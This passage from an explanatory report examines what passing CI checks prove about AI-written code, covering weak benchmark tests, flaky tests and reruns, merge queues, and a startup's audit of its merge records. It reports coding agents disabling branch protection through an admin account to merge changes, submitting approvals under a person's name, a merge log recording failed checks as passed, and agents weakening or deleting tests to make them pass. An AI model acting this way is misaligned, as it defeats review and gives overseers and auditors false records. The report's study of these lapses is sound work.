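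Yu and colleagues searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. They first wrote tests for lines near the fix that the existing tests had missed. Then they had a model write incorrect fixes that still passed, and added tests to reject those. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems, compared with 2% for an earlier project, UTBoost. The stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the previously passing patches from 30 agents. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

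In one of the problems, the fix had to pass a database password to another program as text. Twenty-five wrong patches left out the step that converts other values to text, and all of them passed because the existing test used the password "secret", which is already text. With these patches, a team whose password was stored as a number would lose access to its database, while teams with text passwords would never notice the defect.

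Yu and colleagues' rate of wrong patches, about 20%, is higher than Wang and colleagues' 11%, but the two studies examined different agents, and some of the stricter tests rejected correct patches. The gap probably also reflects how thoroughly each group searched for errors. If so, any one study's rate is closer to a minimum than to a final figure.

Harder problems don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also tried 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, on which the best agent at the time solved only 46%, and could strengthen the tests about as often. Patches written by people can have the same problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an early experiment in which novice programmers' patches also passed the tests the programmers had been given but did worse on independent ones.

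### What maintainers rejected

Stronger tests still measure only behavior. METR (2026) compared the benchmark's test results with the judgments of four maintainers from three of its projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests for 95 problems, and 265 of those pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written a change.

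METR measured the share of problems each agent solved, as judged by the tests and as judged by the maintainers. The maintainers' figure was 24 percentage points lower on average, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that many of the rejections were for functional errors. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the changes fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Claude models.

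So a rejection didn't always mean a defect. A clumsy change that works may slow the next developer down, but it won't overcharge a customer. For a team deciding whether to merge without review, the changes that failed to fix the problem or broke something else are more worrying.

The setting was also harsher than normal work in some ways. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. In other ways it was lenient, since the maintainers ignored missing tests. The tests rarely rejected acceptable changes. In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted one for only one of 27 problems.

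By December 2026, all five models were more than a year old, and developers had moved on to much stronger successors. METR's figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent's changes deserve to merge. They also don't establish whether the gap between tests and maintainers is closing. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' figure was rising more slowly than the test score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when only the leading model of each period was included. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but using one doesn't improve a test suite's ability to detect those that remain.

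### Many checks and no reader

If tests miss defects, a team can add more kinds of checks instead of going back to reading the code. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, described doing this in a post on July 23, 2026, which Seemann (2026) quotes in full in *Releasing AI-generated software*. Martin chose "to not read any of the code written by my agents", because he would lose the speed the agents gave him if he read it. Instead, he used unit tests, Gherkin tests (scenarios in structured plain language), quality metrics, coverage targets, mutation testing and other constraints. Code that passed all of these gave him "very high confidence". According to Seemann, Martin had walked back this practice by October.

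The argument is reasonable, because the checks on Martin's list miss different defects and together could well have caught the shipping error. Mutation testing would have shown that no test covers a $50 order. If somebody had thought to write a scenario based on the shop's offer, it would have given the right charge for that order.

Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code is correct, then decided that this reaction was a reflex, because people who read code also miss many errors. He sees software engineering as essentially a way to get quick feedback on predictions that could turn out false. A test is one such prediction. If it fails, something is wrong, but if it passes, the team learns only that this prediction held. He says the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before code, is leaving out a test, and the team may not notice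 that it is missing.

Even so, Seemann sees no inherent barrier to releasing software that no person has read. The process would only have to be better than one run by people, though he doesn't claim that it already is. He worries more about responsibility, because even a better process would miss some defects, and after a serious failure a court may hold the person who approved the release responsible, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

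How much passing checks prove depends heavily on who wrote them. If one agent misreads the shop's offer and then writes the scenario, the code and the unit tests, all three can agree on the wrong charge, as the code and test did on the invoice date, and still get excellent coverage and mutation scores. This can happen without anyone trying to beat the tests. One scenario from a person who knows the offer might be more useful than several more checks by the same agent.

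Martin may have been right to be confident about his own projects. To show that, he would have needed to count the defects that got past every check, and his post doesn't include that count.

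## Unreliable tests and rerunning until they pass

The two shipping tests give the same result every time they run on the same code, but many real tests are flaky, meaning they can pass on one run and fail on another even though the code hasn't changed. A flaky test may block a correct change, or pass a defective one that it would have caught on another run. Developers notice the false failures more because those hold up merges. They usually rerun whatever failed and accept a later pass.

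### Why one test gives two results

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues studied 201 code changes that had probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. They identified the cause of the flakiness for 161 of them. In 74 of those, the test started background work and didn't wait properly for it to finish. One test for HBase, a database, started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. If the server took longer to respond, the test failed. The developers fixed the test by replacing the pause with a command that waits for the response.

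Another 32 cases involved concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which part acts first. In 19 cases, the result depended on the order in which the tests ran, often because one test left behind data that affected another. Smaller groups involved the network, random numbers or the clock. Suppose a test in the web shop creates an invoice dated today and expects the payment date, a week later, to fall in the same month. The test passes for most of the month and fails in the last week.

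Making a test suite faster can also make it flaky. *Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude* (Warne, 2026) describes 1,360 tests that took about 40 minutes to run one after another. A rewrite cut the time to about four minutes by running many of them in parallel, but the tests relied on shared data that the suite set up only once. After the rewrite, a few tests typically failed in each run, although they passed when run alone.

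The cause of a flaky failure is often hard to find, even with the test and its log at hand. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) used CI logs they collected in early 2026 to examine 86 flaky end-to-end tests, which operate a whole application much as a user would. They couldn't name a cause for 50 of the tests without guessing. The network or an outside service caused 23 of the 86 to fail. For example, a test of the city of Bratislava's website got an error because the live site was unavailable.

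Coding agents may be adding flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used static analysis to search tests from open-source projects for patterns that can cause flakiness. It reports unpredictable values in 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones, and file access in 4.4% and 3.5%, respectively. People were slightly more likely to write tests that wait for background work. A test with one of these patterns isn't necessarily flaky, so the figures suggest a difference but don't measure how often agents' tests fail at random.

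### How common flaky failures are

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) gives the best-known figures, published by Google. About 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result, and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test started to fail after a merge, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. Luo and colleagues had earlier obtained a much lower figure from Google, where flaky tests caused 4.56% of all test failures. The two figures may well be compatible, because a test that a bad change has really broken keeps failing until somebody fixes the code, which adds many failures but only one switch from passing to failing.

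More recent studies measure different things, so they can't show whether the problem has grown. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) covers 4.9 million builds from 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. Excluding reruns that only reflected a maintainer's approval, 52,610 builds were rerun, about 1% of the total. In 68% of those, at least one job both passed and failed on the same code. The count of flaky builds is a minimum, because a flaky failure shows up in the data only if somebody reruns it. About 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed.

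*On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) reports that a quarter of job failures across 80 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, proved flaky when rerun. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 29,911 flaky builds in a year at OpenStack, a cloud computing platform built from hundreds of related projects. One test, which checks that a storage volume stays attached, was flaky in 16 of those projects. OpenStack developers rerun the checks by writing "recheck" in a comment. The paper cites an earlier finding that developers did this in 55% of reviews, and that fewer than half of the rechecks changed the result.

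### The arithmetic of rerunning

Suppose a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails on sound code 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, a sound change passes the whole suite with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so about 63% of sound changes get at least one false failure.

Suppose an agent's change to the web shop introduces a real fault that lets two customers buy the same last item in stock if their orders arrive at nearly the same moment. One test covers this case, but it fails in only 30% of runs because the fault appears only when the timing is right. If ten of every 1,000 changes had a fault like this, the first run would expose about three of them and produce false failures on about 630 changes. An engineer who investigated every failing change would look at more than 200 for each real fault found, which helps explain why teams rerun the tests instead.

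The table shows what happens if the pipeline reruns only the failed tests and accepts one pass. The last two columns give the chance that the one relevant test eventually passes, for the stock fault and for a fault that makes its test fail 90% of the time.

| Runs allowed per test | Sound change passes the suite | Fault seen in 30% of runs passes | Fault seen in 90% of runs passes |
|---|---|---|---|
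| 1 | 37% | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 91% | 19% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 97.3% | 27% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99.2% | 34% |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 47% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 69% |

With three runs, the stock fault blocks the merge only if the test fails all three times. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the fault gets through 97.3% of the time.

In this example, a single rerun eliminates almost all the false failures. Further reruns hardly help sound changes, but each one makes a defective change more likely to pass. Some large projects still allow more than one. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes three reruns for SAP's database, or four runs in all. Chromium, the open-source web browser, allows up to five reruns, and Luo and colleagues reported ten at Google. With ten reruns, a change with a fault that makes its test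 fail nine times out of ten would still pass 69% of the time.

A pass within three runs is almost no evidence against a fault like the stock one. The likelihood ratio for the stock fault is about 0.70 for a pass on the first run and 0.97 for a pass within three. If 20% of a team's changes had faults like this one, 14.9% of the changes that passed on the first run would be defective, compared with 19.6% of those that passed within three runs.

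Three runs could instead provide better evidence than one. If the team required all three to pass, the stock fault would get through only 34% of the time. But if every test in the suite had to pass three times, only 5% of sound changes would merge. It is more practical to rerun only the failed test, on both the old code and the new. In 20 runs on each version, the stock test should fail about six times on the new code and almost never on the old. A test that was already flaky should fail about equally often on both.

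The 37% figure is too pessimistic for many suites because it assumes that tests fail independently. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If the 1,000 tests in the example always failed in groups of ten, a sound change would pass on the first run about 90% of the time. Shared causes also make immediate reruns less useful, because if a service is down for an hour, the tests that depend on it will fail again on the second run.

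### What a pass means under each remedy

If a pipeline reruns failed tests automatically, a pass means that every test passed at least once. Micco describes an option at Google that reports a failure only if a test fails three times in a row. He points out that it encourages developers to ignore flakiness, and that a real failure in a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to show up. Gültekin and colleagues cite a report that SAP uses 500 hours of computing a day on reruns for the main branch of its database alone.

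Buildkite, a CI company, recommends automatic retries in its documentation, *Flaky test management*, partly because they provide more data for detecting flaky tests. Reruns therefore have a use besides unblocking merges, but only if somebody keeps and examines the earlier failures.

Quarantine means taking a flaky test off the list of tests that can block a merge, usually while someone repairs it. Passing the remaining checks then provides no evidence from the quarantined test. A tool at Google automatically quarantined any test that became too flaky and filed a bug report. Micco warned that quarantine could easily hide a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) like the one in the stock example.

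Chromium's records suggest that a strict quarantine, in which a team permanently ignores any test that has ever been flaky, could let many faulty builds pass. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,000 consecutive builds from 2022. In 2,415 of them, at least one test failed on every rerun, which the paper counted as a real fault. In 1,766 of those builds, or 73%, all of the tests that caught a fault had been flaky in some other build. A strict quarantine would have let all 1,766 pass.

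A statistical score is less drastic because it measures degrees of flakiness. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) describes how the company, now called Meta, scores each test by estimating how often it fails when it could have passed on the same code under the same conditions. The model uses existing CI results to separate this probability from the probability that something is really wrong with the code or its surroundings. When the score rises, the test's owner gets a repair ticket, and a test that stays very flaky no longer runs on code changes, so the score can lead to quarantine too.

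The model can't determine whether a failure is real, but the score could help a team decide how seriously to take it. Suppose 2% of changes break some behavior, and its test always fails when they do. If the test has a flakiness score of 0.1%, a failure means a 95% chance that the behavior is broken. If the score is 10%, which is about the minimum for some of Meta's end-to-end tests, the chance is only 17%. A gate that reruns both tests under the same rule doesn't account for this difference.

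Haben and colleagues also cite a scoring system at Apple that reduced flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% of fault detection. Using such scores to choose which tests to repair may therefore reduce flakiness with little loss of fault detection.

### Classifiers that dismiss real faults

Other teams have tried to avoid reruns by predicting which failures are flaky. Haben and colleagues trained a classifier on the vocabulary of Chromium's tests, then evaluated it on the failures in 2,000 later builds. When it labeled a failure as flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time. But it also labeled 1,768 of the 2,320 real failures (76.2%) as flaky.

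Both figures can be true because almost all of the failures were flaky. The trial's 217,503 flaky failures made up 98.9% of the total, so a program that called every failure flaky would have been right that often and caught no faults. A version trained on individual failures wrongly dismissed 20.3% of the real failures as flaky. Adding each test's running time and history reduced false alarms but raised the share of real failures dismissed to 42.3%.

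The classifier would have dismissed the 76.2%, but Chromium's developers didn't act on its labels. The figure also leaves out faults like the one in the stock example, because a failure had to persist through every rerun to count as real. An intermittent fault in the browser would have counted as a flaky test, and the classifier would have scored better for labeling it that way.

Newer language-model detectors have a more basic problem with unfamiliar projects. Gültekin and colleagues built two that looked accurate on data from familiar projects. On projects absent from the training data, one found 2% of the flaky tests and the other 12%, and neither did meaningfully better than giving the same answer for every test. They found nearly all the flaky tests in a hand-picked collection, where the cause tended to be visible in the test code. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*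 (2026) reports that general-purpose models also struggled with the task. A slow price feed or an overloaded server doesn't appear in a test's code, so Gültekin and colleagues recommend judging each failure from its log and the conditions of the run.

A test can also be flaky because of a bug in the code it tests. Of the fixes Luo and colleagues studied, 24% changed the code under test, and 94% of those fixed a bug in it. So roughly one in four or five of the flaky tests that developers fixed had a real bug behind it. Micco says that developers at Google sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found it was real, but he doesn't say how often.

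### When no person sees the failure

A developer who reads the failed stock test will see that it expected one order and found two. A slow network would not usually cause that, so the developer may recognize a real bug even if the next run passes. A script that reruns failed tests lets the change merge once they pass, regardless of why they failed. GitHub records how many attempts a build took, and Ge and Zhang show a build that failed twice before it succeeded, but the merge gate treats a success on the third attempt the same as one on the first.

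How much protection a team loses this way depends on what its developers did before. At TELUS, developers systematically reran any failure that was unclear or that they suspected was flaky. If they checked only whether the rerun passed, a script that reruns failures does the same job faster. Even without reruns, a first run can miss a frequent failure. One test in the Bashi AI codebase failed three of five local runs while CI passed.

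Unlike a simple script, a coding agent can read the log, but it may draw the wrong conclusion. Pan (2026), in *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans*, argues that an experienced engineer knows which tests to distrust, while an agent tends to treat any failure as proof that its code is wrong. The agent might then add needless retries and longer time limits until the test happens to pass, or abandon a correct change for a worse one. Pan recommends checking whether the test also fails without the change, and telling the agent which tests are known to be flaky. The argument is plausible, but Pan offers no measurements of how often agents make these mistakes.

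In a first-hand account, *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn (2026) estimates that he spent an evening and used about two million tokens (the units of text that AI models process) having agents debug symptoms of one badly designed test suite. The first wave of failures was unrelated to the pull requests they were blocking. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports that agents have also gotten checks to pass by weakening or deleting the test.

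*Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) reports that Google's repair agent skips tests known to be flaky, tests that were already failing, and any failure on a change that an automated tool made. The first two rules prevent pointless fixes, but they depend on Google already knowing which tests are unreliable, and a smaller team may not have a list of them.

Agents can do much better when finding the cause is the task. *How We Used Agentic AI to Fix Kong Gateway's Flakiest Tests* (2026) describes how Kong, which makes software for managing traffic between programs, ran agents on its 15 flakiest tests. One agent read the logs of recent failures and proposed a fix, and others reran the tests until they had passed enough times in a row. If the failure recurred, the agents tried again, and a person reviewed each successful fix. In a week and a half, the agents fixed 12 of the 15. One test had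 been failing at random for five years because the product put some of its settings in an unpredictable order.

The number of consecutive passes matters. In *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*, a developer at the software consultancy thoughtbot had an agent run the flaky tests in batches of five at first, when the errors occurred 20% of the time, and later in batches of 100. A test that fails in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of passing five in a row, and one that fails in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row.

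Another of Kong's tests sent ten login requests at once, and occasionally one of them failed. The agent found and fixed a small bug in the code that keeps simultaneous requests from interfering with one another. The test failed again during the streak, and a new agent found a race condition in the code that manages login sessions. A gate that required only a single pass would probably have merged the first fix and left the main fault in place.

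## Whether the record shows what was tested and who approved it

A pass applies to one revision of the code, one set of tests and one time. If other changes merge after the tests run, the pass applies to an outdated version of the program. An approval can go out of date in the same way, because GitHub stores it with the revision it covered. So even if every test is reliable, it may be unclear whether the merged code was tested or whether a person approved it.

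### Two changes that pass alone and break together

Suppose two coding agents are working on the web shop at the same time. One renames the function `shipping` to `delivery_fee` and updates every place that calls it. The other adds the delivery charge to the invoice by calling `shipping`. Both start from the same version of the main branch. Each change passes its checks, because nothing on the first agent's branch uses the old name any more, and the old name still works on the second agent's branch. The changes are in different files, so the version control software combines them without reporting a conflict. The shop's code now calls a function that doesn't exist and crashes when it tries to produce an invoice.

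*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pending changes conflicted in Uber's Android and iOS code. A real conflict meant that a change would have passed by itself, and the changes ahead of it would have passed without it, but together they broke the main branch. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two pending changes to the same part of the code and 40% with 16. Changes based on a version of the main branch that was one to ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking it.

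Changes that each pass their own tests can slow an app when combined, even if they don't crash it. Before one release of Uber's rider app, developers merged hundreds of such changes within minutes. Together they slowed the app so much that the release was late, and engineers spent hours finding the few changes responsible.

Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted changes break main less often. Mergify, which sells merge queues, covers 153,000 merges by 160 teams over 90 days in 2026 in *Inside the Trenches of CI/CD*. AI-assisted pull requests broke main about half as often as the others. But the breakage rate varied 16-fold with team size, so some of the difference may come from which teams use AI. If "broke main" means that a check failed there, the comparison also leaves out defects the tests don't detect.

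### How a merge queue prevents the conflict

GitHub's branch protection can require a branch to include the latest version of main before it merges. This would stop the broken invoice, but each merge then leaves every other waiting branch out of date. If ten pull requests are waiting and each one updates after every merge, the team runs the checks 55 times to merge them all.

A merge queue does the updating itself. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the two shop changes would go through these steps:

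1. Both pull requests pass their own checks. Someone with write access adds the rename to the queue, then the invoice change.
2. The queue creates a temporary branch containing the latest main and the rename, and starts the required checks on it.
3. Without waiting for the result, the queue creates a second temporary branch containing main, the rename and the invoice change, and starts the checks there too.
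4. The first branch passes, so the rename can merge. The second fails because the invoice calls a function that the rename removed.
5. The queue drops the invoice change and gives the reason on its pull request. The author can switch to the new name and try again.

If the rename had failed instead, the queue would have dropped it, rebuilt the second branch without it and run those checks again. GitHub (2023) quotes a customer, Block, as saying the queue "practically eliminated" build failures after merging, which used to happen several times a week.

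The queue's tests are no better than the tests on the pull request. If no test produces an invoice, the second branch passes and the broken code merges. The queue also tests a different revision from the one on the pull request, so an auditor has to look at the temporary branch to see what passed.

The evidence is weaker still when an administrator allows a pull request that failed its checks to merge as part of a group, as long as the last pull request in the group passes. GitHub suggests this setting for teams whose tests fail intermittently. The last pull request's branch contains all the group's changes, so its pass covers the combined code. But a change with an intermittent fault gets another chance to pass, much as it would with a rerun.

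### What batching and speculation cost

The simplest queue tests one change at a time. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 changes a day and 30 minutes of tests for each, the last one waits more than 20 days. Larger teams therefore have to test changes together or test several possible future versions of the code at once.

Batching runs the tests once for a whole group of changes. If each of 20 changes has an independent 5% chance of causing a failure, the batch passes only 36% of the time. When it fails, the team has to split the batch and test the parts. According to the Uber paper, Chromium's queue ran a large test suite on a batch every few hours, and the suite took about four hours. A failure rejected the entire batch, and people had to work out which change was at fault. A passing batch doesn't show that each change works on its own, because a later change may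 fix a fault in an earlier one.

Speculation means testing a change before the changes ahead of it in the queue have merged or failed. GitHub's procedure tests each change as if all those ahead of it will pass, and has to redo work when one doesn't. A queue could avoid waiting by testing every possible outcome, but three changes would need up to seven builds and ten would need up to 1,023 (2^n − 1 for n changes).

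Uber addressed this with SubmitQueue, a system that predicts which changes will pass and spends its computing time on the most likely combinations. It also works out which changes can't affect one another, so that they can merge in parallel. *CI at Scale* (2025) reports that by 2025 SubmitQueue handled tens of thousands of changes a month from more than four thousand engineers. It also reports that later improvements, including predicting build times and skipping unlikely combinations, reduced Uber's use of CI resources by about 53% and the 95th-percentile waiting time by 37%.

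Most teams have neither Uber's software nor its budget. Danjou, in *Merge queues built for humans*, argues that when agents produce the changes, the real limit is whether a team can afford to run its suite hundreds of times a day. A failure near the front of the queue discards the work behind it, and a flaky test can mislead the search for the faulty change. Danjou founded Mergify and so has a product to sell, but Uber's experience supports the point about cost.

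### Running only some of the tests

Test selection means running only the tests that a change seems likely to affect. Stripe, the payments company, has about 100,000 tests for its main Ruby code. It runs about 5% of them on an average build, and at least half of its builds run fewer than 0.5%. To decide which tests a change could affect, Stripe records the files that each test opens.

If a test selection tool chooses correctly, the tests it skips would have passed anyway. The risk is that a test depends on something the tool doesn't track. Datadog's *Test Impact Analysis*, the manual for one such tool, warns that the default setup can't detect changes to outside libraries, compiler options, external services or the data files that some tests read.

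The gap for libraries is awkward because dependency updates were among the first changes teams allowed to merge automatically. An update might edit a single line in a list of library versions, and the tool could then skip the tests that use the library. The check might then report "success" after running very few relevant tests. A team can prevent this by marking the list as a file that always triggers every test.

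Anthropic had a different problem. Its selection service couldn't keep up with its CI jobs, so the company often reran tests unnecessarily (Galbraith, 2026, *CI is changing*). The number of jobs grew 25-fold over six months, and Anthropic patched the service three times before it found a lasting solution, according to its *Agentic coding is straining CI*. Unnecessary runs waste computing time but don't let extra defects through. Anthropic also reports that its CI fetches a copy of the code about 25 million times a day, which is more than 800 times for each merged change even at 30,000 merges a day.

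### Moving the tests to after the merge

A team can also merge changes before running the larger test suite. Google was partly doing this by 2017, when it could no longer run its regression tests on every change individually, even with enormous computing resources. Changes went through a smaller round of tests before merging, and developers waited longer to learn whether they had broken anything else. If the later tests fail, someone has to find the faulty change among all those merged in the meantime and undo it, which is the work Uber built SubmitQueue to avoid.

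Anthropic has moved closer to Google's approach by relying more on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment. TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026) reports that the company couldn't effectively use a merge queue that locks the whole repository, because hundreds or thousands of changes can merge while tests are still running. At 30,000 merges a day, about 625 changes merge during a half-hour test run. Conflicts still happen, and the company says Claude usually fixes them quickly.

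Wang's account of the Claude Code team, also from 2026, includes required CI and a merge queue, so Anthropic still does some testing before the merge. But for changes that Anthropic tests mainly after the merge, a passing result at merge time is weaker evidence than it used to be. The more useful record is the test run on the exact version that the company deploys, which may contain hundreds of changes.

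The delay may matter little to customers, as long as nothing reaches them before the later tests finish. Slack, the messaging company, once ran most of its tests before merging. After it reworked its testing, flakiness per pull request fell by more than 90%, with no measurable increase in customer-reported defects. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because customers don't notice or report every defect.

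### Bashi AI's records

Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, needed its merge records to satisfy an independent auditor. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its clients' data. One criterion is that the company authorizes, tests and approves changes in a controlled way. Bashi AI decided to show this through separation of duties, meaning that no one can approve their own change. A change could enter the main branch or production only after an account other than the author's had approved it and a required check had passed.

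The engineering team had three people. Adam Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. One session assigned work and ran the merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The two engineers also used agents, through their own accounts, and no agent had its own account.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agent sessions. It covers all 786 pull requests the company merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. At least 229 involved agents, according to explicit markers. Manji inferred that another 428 did because they came from the lead's account, and agent sessions had opened 330 of the 342 such pull requests in the period with transcripts.

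For each merge, a short algorithm tested whether the evidence was in place beforehand:

1. Find the approvals that came before the merge from accounts other than the author's, ignoring any that GitHub had dismissed or that the same reviewer had replaced with a later review.
2. Require at least one of those approvals to cover the pull request's final revision.
3. Find every run of the required check on that revision that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails the test.
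4. Take the run that started last, and require it to have succeeded and finished before the merge.

The algorithm doesn't rely on GitHub enforcing its own rules, so it can find merges that bypassed them. It does accept a check that failed at first but passed on a rerun before the merge.

Manji divided the merges into three periods. The table leaves out 63 pull requests from a dependency bot.

| Period | Merges | Approved on the final revision | Check passed on it before merging | Both |
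|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from October 3, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, into main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none. The transition period is more worrying because the approval rule was supposed to apply then. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during a recorded security emergency, scripts repeatedly switched off enforcement for administrators, merged a change and switched enforcement back on. Every change to the protection settings in the transcripts was made by agent sessions, which could do this because the lead's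 account had administrator rights.

The four transition merges without a passing check all happened on October 1. After someone or something reran a failed job, the merge script read a combined status for the pull request instead of the required check itself. The script treated CI as passed and merged all four, and the change log recorded them as passing. The required check had failed on three of them and hadn't started on the fourth before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the four changes may have been fine. The log was still wrong, and with enforcement off, nothing else would have stopped a defective change.

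### The 71 approvals that agents submitted

From October 3, all 263 merges into main met the rule. For 192 of them, the approval came from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had only an approval from the lead's account, and an agent session submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it, but GitHub's record shows one person's change and another person's approval.

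According to Manji, some approvals of these changes relayed the lead's own decision, and others left the decision to the session. Nobody recorded which kind each approval was, so no one can now tell from the records.

Most of the lead account's approvals went through a script that approved a change only if every check had passed. Such an approval alone adds no evidence beyond the checks. The session did review the code first, which added some scrutiny, but an auditor would probably assume a person had done that review. By October 16, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

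The engineers' approvals don't prove that a person read all the code. One engineer told Manji that agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and made the decision after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Both engineers said review mattered most when they compared a change with something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values.

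The record of an approval can also omit its conditions. The same engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Agents had built a redesign as a stack of eight pull requests. In a stack, each pull request builds on the branch of the one below, and only the bottom one builds on main. On October 14, an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven downward, one into the next, in 58 seconds.

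The first of these merges had a valid approval and a passing check. But each merge added a new revision to the pull request below it. The next six pull requests therefore merged with approvals for an earlier revision, and before the required check had started on the new one. The checks started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all six passed.

GitHub allowed the merges because Bashi AI's rules protected only main and production. Under those rules, the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, needed a new approval and a new passing check before it could enter main, and it got both. This is a reasonable way to merge a stack if somebody reviews the combined change properly. The record can't show how closely the engineer reviewed it the second time.

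### How far the study can be trusted, and its remedies

The study covers one startup, one repository and three people, and the enforced period lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers who answered the questions. The transcripts came only from the lead's computer, so agents may also have submitted some of the engineers' approvals. Coding agents helped with the analysis and the writing, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The counts are more convincing than the explanations because they come mainly from GitHub's records and the transcripts. The study doesn't compare defect rates, so the counts don't measure quality, and the 71 changes may have been as sound as the rest.

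Manji recommends giving each agent role its own GitHub identity, so that the record no longer shows a person's name for an agent's action. Separate identities aren't enough, because any agent that can open pull requests on GitHub can also submit approvals. The team should therefore require approval from a code owner and list only people as code owners. Agents could still open, review and merge pull requests, but their approvals wouldn't meet this requirement, and only people could change the protection settings. People would also have to keep their own credentials away from the agents.

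Personal approval seems practical at Bashi AI's scale. The lead would have had to personally approve about five more merges a day to cover the 71. A company that merges thousands of changes a day would have to reserve personal approval for a small share of them.

Other remedies take less work. A merge script should read the result of the specific required check on the final revision instead of a summary. Reviewers who want a condition met before the merge should request changes, which blocks the merge, instead of writing the condition in an approval. A team that merges stacks and wants evidence for each step can extend the rules to the working branches.

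Bashi AI had corrected its merge script by the end of the study. Three days later, agents were still acting through the lead's account and the stack branches remained unprotected. Manji planned to introduce separate identities before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals agents had submitted.

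## Code written to satisfy the checks

Coding agents usually use a test suite both to guide the writing of a change and to check the finished version. They run the tests, edit the code and repeat until everything passes. A pass reached this way is weaker evidence that the code is correct than a pass on the first try, because the agent has discarded every version that failed and kept one that passed. That version may be correct, or it may contain a mistake the tests can't detect. This can happen even when the agent follows its instructions. Some agents have also altered the tests, or written code that works only on the test inputs.

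### What early repair tools produced

Researchers ran into this problem years before coding agents existed with tools that repair programs automatically. One of these tools, GenProg, starts from a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It makes random edits by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the program, and runs the tests on each version. It then recombines the more successful versions and stops when one passes every test. An early evaluation credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 defects.

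Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools. Many had been accepted without producing the right output on the tests, because some test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Most of the patches that did produce the right output on the tests were still incorrect.

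| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a patch that really passed | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

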